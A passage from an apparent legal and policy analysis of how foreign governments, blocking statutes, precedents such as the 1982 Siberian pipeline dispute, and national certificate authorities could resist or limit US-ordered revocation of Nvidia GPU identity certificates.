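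A separate safe harbour could address Nvidia's fear of admitting that its screening failed. If Nvidia reported a diversion soon after discovering it, the government could agree not to treat the revocation itself as evidence that Nvidia knew the chips would be diverted when it sold them. Prosecutors could still use emails or other records from the time. The government would give up little, because without the report it might never have learned of the diversion.

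## When states disagree about a revocation order

Another government may reject a BIS revocation order even if BIS has strong evidence and no improper motive, because an American-designed GPU can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers from several more.

Suppose a Singapore company owns 200 Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a German bank, a Malaysian university and a Chinese software firm. BIS decides that serving the Chinese firm requires a licence, which the owner does not have, and orders Nvidia to revoke the GPUs' identities. Assume that BIS has the power to do this and that nobody has broken Malaysian or Singaporean law.

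International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do anywhere. The United States also claims authority over American goods after they leave the country, which other states dispute. In this example, each government could give orders to somebody:

| State | Ground for jurisdiction | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia is an American company and would sign the revocation there | Nvidia must revoke the certificates |
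| United States | The GPUs are of US origin | The owner and tenants must stop using the GPUs or risk US penalties |
| Malaysia | The GPUs are on its territory | The data centre must admit inspectors, or keep the GPUs running |
| Singapore | The owner is a Singapore company | The owner must drop the Chinese tenant, or must not comply with BIS |
| Germany and China | Each has a company among the tenants | Its own company must leave, or must ignore the revocation |

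The United States has both accepted grounds for giving Nvidia an order. But it needs the disputed ground to justify this order, because the alleged offence is a Singapore company renting out computers in Malaysia. Malaysia could therefore accept that the United States may give Nvidia orders and still object to the reason for this one.

Malaysia cannot make anyone in California restore a certificate. It could pressure any business Nvidia has in Malaysia, which might leave Nvidia with two contradictory orders. It is unclear whether Malaysian or Singaporean law already lets either government forbid compliance with a BIS order.

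### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The closest legal precedent is a dispute over compressors for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for the pipeline. This stopped General Electric from supplying rotors to the European companies building the compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In June 1982, Reagan extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made the equipment under American licences.

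One of those subsidiaries was Dresser France, which had agreed to supply 21 compressors. Its Texan parent had licensed it the technology in 1976, years before the ban. The French government requisitioned the compressors, and employees who disobeyed faced penalties under French law (Appleton, *Dresser Industries*, 1984). On 26 August 1982, Dresser France shipped three to the Soviet port of Riga.

Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department applied for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American exports, and got it the same day. Twelve days later, the order covered only oil and gas equipment. The department also issued orders against five other European companies.

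Dresser argued that the United States should not punish a company for something another government had forced it to do, a defence known as foreign sovereign compulsion. The US administration replied that Dresser France had not tried to escape the French order and had encouraged France to issue it. Nvidia would face the same reply if it quietly asked Malaysia to forbid the revocation.

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, had already objected that neither accepted ground applied, because the companies were incorporated in Europe, had their registered offices there and were acting there. It said the equipment's origin was not enough, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also argued that the United States would not tolerate similar demands on its own companies, since US law forbids them to take part in certain foreign boycotts.

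The US administration argued that American ownership gave it jurisdiction over Dresser France, wherever the company was incorporated. It also said that licensed technology still belonged to the American licensor and so remained under US control. The second argument would be weaker for a GPU, which Nvidia has sold outright.

A Dutch court considered the ban in September 1982, after Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, cited it as a reason not to deliver equipment to a French buyer. The court refused to give effect to the ban. Under the protective principle, states can sometimes regulate conduct abroad that threatens their security. According to Appleton, the court held that the United States could not use this principle against American subsidiaries unless its national security or creditworthiness was at stake.

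The dispute ended on 13 November 1982, when Reagan had the Commerce Department withdraw the controls. An American court had twice refused to suspend the penalties against Dresser but never decided whether the United States had jurisdiction over the French company. Appleton calls the sanctions an overwhelming failure, partly because Washington could not effectively enforce them against foreign companies using American technology.

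### How chips differ from compressors

France could defeat the American ban because the compressors and the people who could ship them were in France. A revocation happens in the United States, so BIS would not need anyone in Malaysia to cooperate. That makes the order easier to carry out and puts the United States on firmer legal ground than in 1982.

The reason for the controls also matters. Reagan's administration relied on its power to restrict exports for foreign-policy reasons, and the European Community used this to argue that the protective principle could not apply. The United States defends its chip controls mainly on national security grounds, which could bring them within the exception that the Dutch court recognised. But a foreign judge might doubt the security threat if Washington was also licensing powerful chips for sale to China and taking a share of the revenue.

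Dresser objected that the ban applied to technology it had licensed and contracts it had signed before anyone announced the restrictions. The Singapore company could make a similar objection if it bought its GPUs before the US rule on remote access took effect in November 2026. Appleton found little legal authority for either side on the timing question, but warned that retroactive controls make the United States look like an unreliable trading partner.

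### The EU blocking statute

Some governments have passed blocking statutes, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to comply with specified foreign measures. The European Union's statute, adopted in 1996, covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. Those are US measures against Cuba and Iran, so the statute would not stop a German bank from complying with a BIS order about chips. If the EU added the chip controls to the annex, its courts would also have to refuse to recognize foreign decisions enforcing them, under an article that Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022) describes.

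The leading case shows how awkward the statute can be for a company. In 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, the German company Telekom cancelled its telephone and internet contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom gave no reasons and did not ask the European Commission for an exemption. The Deutsche Telekom group made about half of its turnover in the United States.

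The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) held that the ban on complying with listed US laws applies even if no US official has told the company to comply. A company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if it appears to be obeying a listed law, it has to prove that it had another motive. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses.

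If the chip controls were on the list, a German bank that left the Malaysian data centre after a failed check might have to prove that it left to protect its data. That explanation would be plausible if Nvidia reported only that the chip was "revoked". It would be harder to prove if Nvidia gave diversion as the reason, because the bank would know that the chip was genuine. Publishing reasons helps to expose a biased authority, but it could make it harder for relying parties in a country with a blocking statute to justify leaving.

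### China's new rules

China's latest law of this kind is broader. Decree 835, which the State Council published on 13 April 2026, has no fixed list of foreign laws. Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) reproduces the decree's first articles. Officials consider whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China or its citizens and companies, and anything else they think relevant. Once they identify a measure as improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption.

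According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, China can penalize foreign companies by putting them on a Malicious Entity List, freezing their assets in China, restricting their trade and fining them. It can also issue a prohibition order barring a particular company from complying with the foreign measure. A Chinese company that suffers a loss from the measure can sue whoever carried it out.

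In the Malaysian example, the Chinese software firm could therefore sue Nvidia in a Chinese court if the revocation disrupted its work. A Chinese cloud company that rejected revoked GPUs could also be in trouble, since it would arguably be helping to enforce the American order. Both would require Chinese officials to identify the order, or the rule behind it, as improper, which they do not appear to have done for any US chip control.

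A companion regulation, Decree 834, could apply even without that step. According to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026), foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies can face investigation, trade restrictions and investment bans. It is unclear whether refusing to vouch for a chip counts as disrupting supply.

China has already used its blocking rules. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry told Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. The ministry acted under rules older than Decree 835, and the case concerned Iranian oil, so it is only indirect evidence of how China would respond to a revocation. The threat to Nvidia depends on how much business the company still has in China, so growing sales of licensed H200s would give Beijing more leverage.

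### Beijing's suspicion of remote control

China has already objected to the possibility of American control over chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one, and days later published its statement against kill switches.

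Revocation doesn't need a backdoor, but the Chinese regulator may not care much about the difference between the two. If BIS ordered Nvidia to revoke the identities of GPUs in a Chinese data centre, officials who suspected that Washington could use American chips for its own ends would have an actual example.

In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington objected again, to the three chip bills bound for the defence bill. Chow quotes its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and telling the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Liu did not threaten a specific response in the quoted remarks, but Decree 834 had already given China a way to punish companies for this kind of disruption.

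### How a state can cancel the effect

A foreign government can stop a revocation from taking effect within its borders, without fighting Nvidia over its signing key, if it can control the people who check certificates. The simplest method is for a regulator to require every verifier in the country to skip the query to Nvidia's status service, or to accept a GPU that Nvidia has revoked for diversion.

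A government could also set up its own root of trust, so that local customers no longer depended on Nvidia's certificates. It could do this even after a revocation:

1. An official reads the GPU's identity certificate and checks Nvidia's signature. Revocation does not erase the signature, so it still shows that Nvidia once certified the key.
2. The GPU signs a fresh random number, which proves that it holds the matching private key.
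3. A state certificate authority signs a new certificate for the same key.
4. Local verifiers store the state's root certificate and accept any GPU whose chain leads to it.

A government could certify chips itself, much as the Open Compute Project's draft lets a data-centre operator certify its own. Verifiers would have to accept the government's root certificate, and Nvidia would still supply the reference values that show whether the firmware is sound. Customers would also have to trust the government not to certify a counterfeit or a chip with altered firmware.

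A rival root would help a Chinese cloud company with Chinese customers far more than it would help the data centre in Malaysia. The German bank has no reason to install a Malaysian root certificate, and its regulator might object if it did.

### What Russian websites did

The best evidence of how this works in practice concerns Russian websites, not chips. In 2022 several Western certificate authorities withdrew from Russia. *Where .ru?* (Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, 2022) measured what happened to Russian domains, including 107 belonging to organisations under US or UK sanctions. DigiCert had revoked all 308 certificates it had issued for the sanctioned domains, and Sectigo all 164. Other authorities revoked very few: GlobalSign 23 out of 905, and the American non-profit Let's Encrypt about 1% of 16,000. Jonker and colleagues suspect that the website owners requested some of these revocations.

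In March 2022 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development launched a national certificate authority. By mid-May researchers had found only 170 of its certificates in use, while other authorities had issued more than 800,000 for Russian domains in the same period. Most of the affected sites had switched to another foreign supplier. The major browsers did not trust the Russian root, so visitors had to install it by hand or use a Russian browser.

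Foreign certificate suppliers became harder to find in 2026. GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies on 13 June. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reports that GlobalSign's Russian arm blamed new CA/Browser Forum rules that required certificate authorities to screen customers against US and European sanctions lists. *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом. Российским сайтам снова показывают красную карточку* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nine foreign certificate authorities revoked 7,136 certificates held by 620 Russian organisations between 5 June and 15 September. GlobalSign accounted for about two-thirds of them.

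Those figures probably overstate the effect of sanctions. They include 614 revocations by HARICA, a Greek academic certificate authority, and Antipov describes HARICA's mass revocations on 20 and 25 July as part of the same wave. But HARICA was correcting technical faults on those dates, and customers elsewhere in Europe also lost certificates. RWTH Aachen's *Urgent revocation of Harica SSL certificates* (2026) warned the German university's staff about the first batch, and HARICA's *Upcoming Certificate Revocation on 2026-07-25* (2026) attributes the second to a missing entry in the certificates.

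Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) traces the Russian banks' moves between certificate suppliers. They had moved to GlobalSign in 2022 and went to HARICA when GlobalSign dropped them. HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates, saying that it checked only who controlled a domain and was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July the Greek body that supervises such services appeared to confirm that the disputed certificates were gone, and referred the case to Greece's financial sanctions unit. The banks moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority. Within days, seven of them had begun using certificates from the Russian state.

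The national authority was therefore of little use to Russia while website owners had alternatives, but it was available once they had none. It also put users at risk, because a browser that trusts a state's root will accept that state's certificate for any website, which could let officials read encrypted traffic. When Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate in 2019, Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it.

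Chip owners would reach the last stage sooner, because only Nvidia certifies its chips and no foreign certifier is available. They would also meet less resistance, because a company renting GPUs can choose its own verifier, whereas a bank's website has to work in browsers that a few American companies control. In a country with many domestic customers and a government willing to run a root, a revocation might lose most of its effect within weeks. If BIS used the power often, other governments would have a reason to prepare their own roots in advance.

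### Consent written into the sale

The simplest way to prevent a conflict would be for Nvidia to require each buyer, by contract, to accept that BIS may order a revocation wherever the chip is. In another paper from the dispute, the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that sales and licences of American technology had included a similar promise, to obey US re-export rules, since the early 1950s.

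The European Community objected strongly to such clauses. It argued that a private contract cannot create jurisdiction that international law denies, and that a company cannot give away its government's right to protest. So if the Singapore company had signed such a clause, Nvidia would have a good defence against the company's lawsuit, but Malaysia could still object. The clause also would not bind the tenants or later buyers of the GPUs.

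Consent is still useful because the buyer can't then complain of having had no warning. The contract would be fairer if it specified which rules could lead to revocation and whether later changes to those rules would apply to chips already sold.

### Agreements between governments

A government can promise things that a buyer cannot. Under an agreement with the United States, Malaysia could promise to investigate reports of diversion and not to tell local companies to ignore a revocation. In return, BIS could promise to share its evidence and to lift a hold if Malaysia showed that the hold was mistaken.

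BIS could offer more flexible export rules in return for cooperation on revocation. Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to recommend whether to allow such flexibility for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. Malaysia might accept revocation more readily if cooperation made it easier to import GPUs. The text also directs the department to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws restrict data transfers, and an agreement with such a country could settle the details.

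Under China's Decree 835, when China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, they may resolve the matter by treaty, through diplomats or in talks between the responsible agencies. But an agreement with China about smuggled chips is hard to imagine while the two governments disagree about whether China should have the chips. Agreements are more realistic with the countries that smugglers route chips through.

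### Confirmation by the host state

BIS could also ask the chips' supposed host country to confirm the facts before a revocation becomes permanent. Malaysian inspectors, for example, can enter a Malaysian data centre and run attestation on each GPU, which BIS cannot do without permission. The owner could answer the inspectors without hiring lawyers in Washington. HARICA's reply to the demands for revocation supports this arrangement, because a certificate authority is poorly placed to decide who has broken the law and a public authority in the country concerned may be better at it.

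The request should go to the country from which the chips went missing, not the country where they ended up. China would be unlikely to confirm that a server in Shenzhen was there illegally, but Malaysia could confirm that the server was no longer in Malaysia. This would not prove where the server was, but it would rule out the most common innocent explanation, that it was still in Malaysia.

A host state might delay its answer to protect a local company, but a time limit would reduce such delays. BIS could place a temporary hold and give Malaysia ten days to inspect the site, after which BIS could proceed with the revocation on its own evidence. If Malaysia did inspect and found all 200 GPUs, BIS should have to explain in writing why it still wanted to revoke their identities.

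Confirmation can settle a dispute about facts, such as whether GPUs have been moved. In the Malaysian example, though, the GPUs have never moved, and inspectors would find every one of them. The two governments would still disagree about whose rule determines whether a Singapore company may rent them to a Chinese firm.

### Comity

Courts have a doctrine for such disputes called comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests and sometimes deferring to them. In its 1982 objections, the European Community quoted American legal sources that tell courts to consider each state's vital interests, the hardship that conflicting orders would cause, where the conduct takes place, and the nationality of the person who must act. In the *Timberlane* case, an American appeals court also listed which state's enforcement is more likely to achieve compliance.

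Most of these factors favour the United States when BIS orders Nvidia to sign a revocation, since an American company would be acting on American soil. They favour Malaysia if BIS orders the data centre to shut down the GPUs or hand over its tenants' names. The university complicates the first conclusion because it would lose a trusted service through no fault of its own. A judge who took comity seriously might therefore ask BIS to exempt the GPUs the university uses, or to give the university time to move.

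A judge may never get to apply comity, because American courts can review so little of BIS's work. The European Community anticipated this problem and argued that if courts could not balance the two sides' interests, the government should do so when it wrote the rules.

BIS could follow that advice by adding a step to any future revocation procedure. Before ordering the revocation of a chip's identity abroad, it would have to record which other states had a claim to regulate the chip's owner or users, whether it had consulted them, and why a narrower order would not work. For the GPUs in Malaysia, the narrower order would probably require the owner to drop the Chinese tenant, with revocation only if the owner refused.
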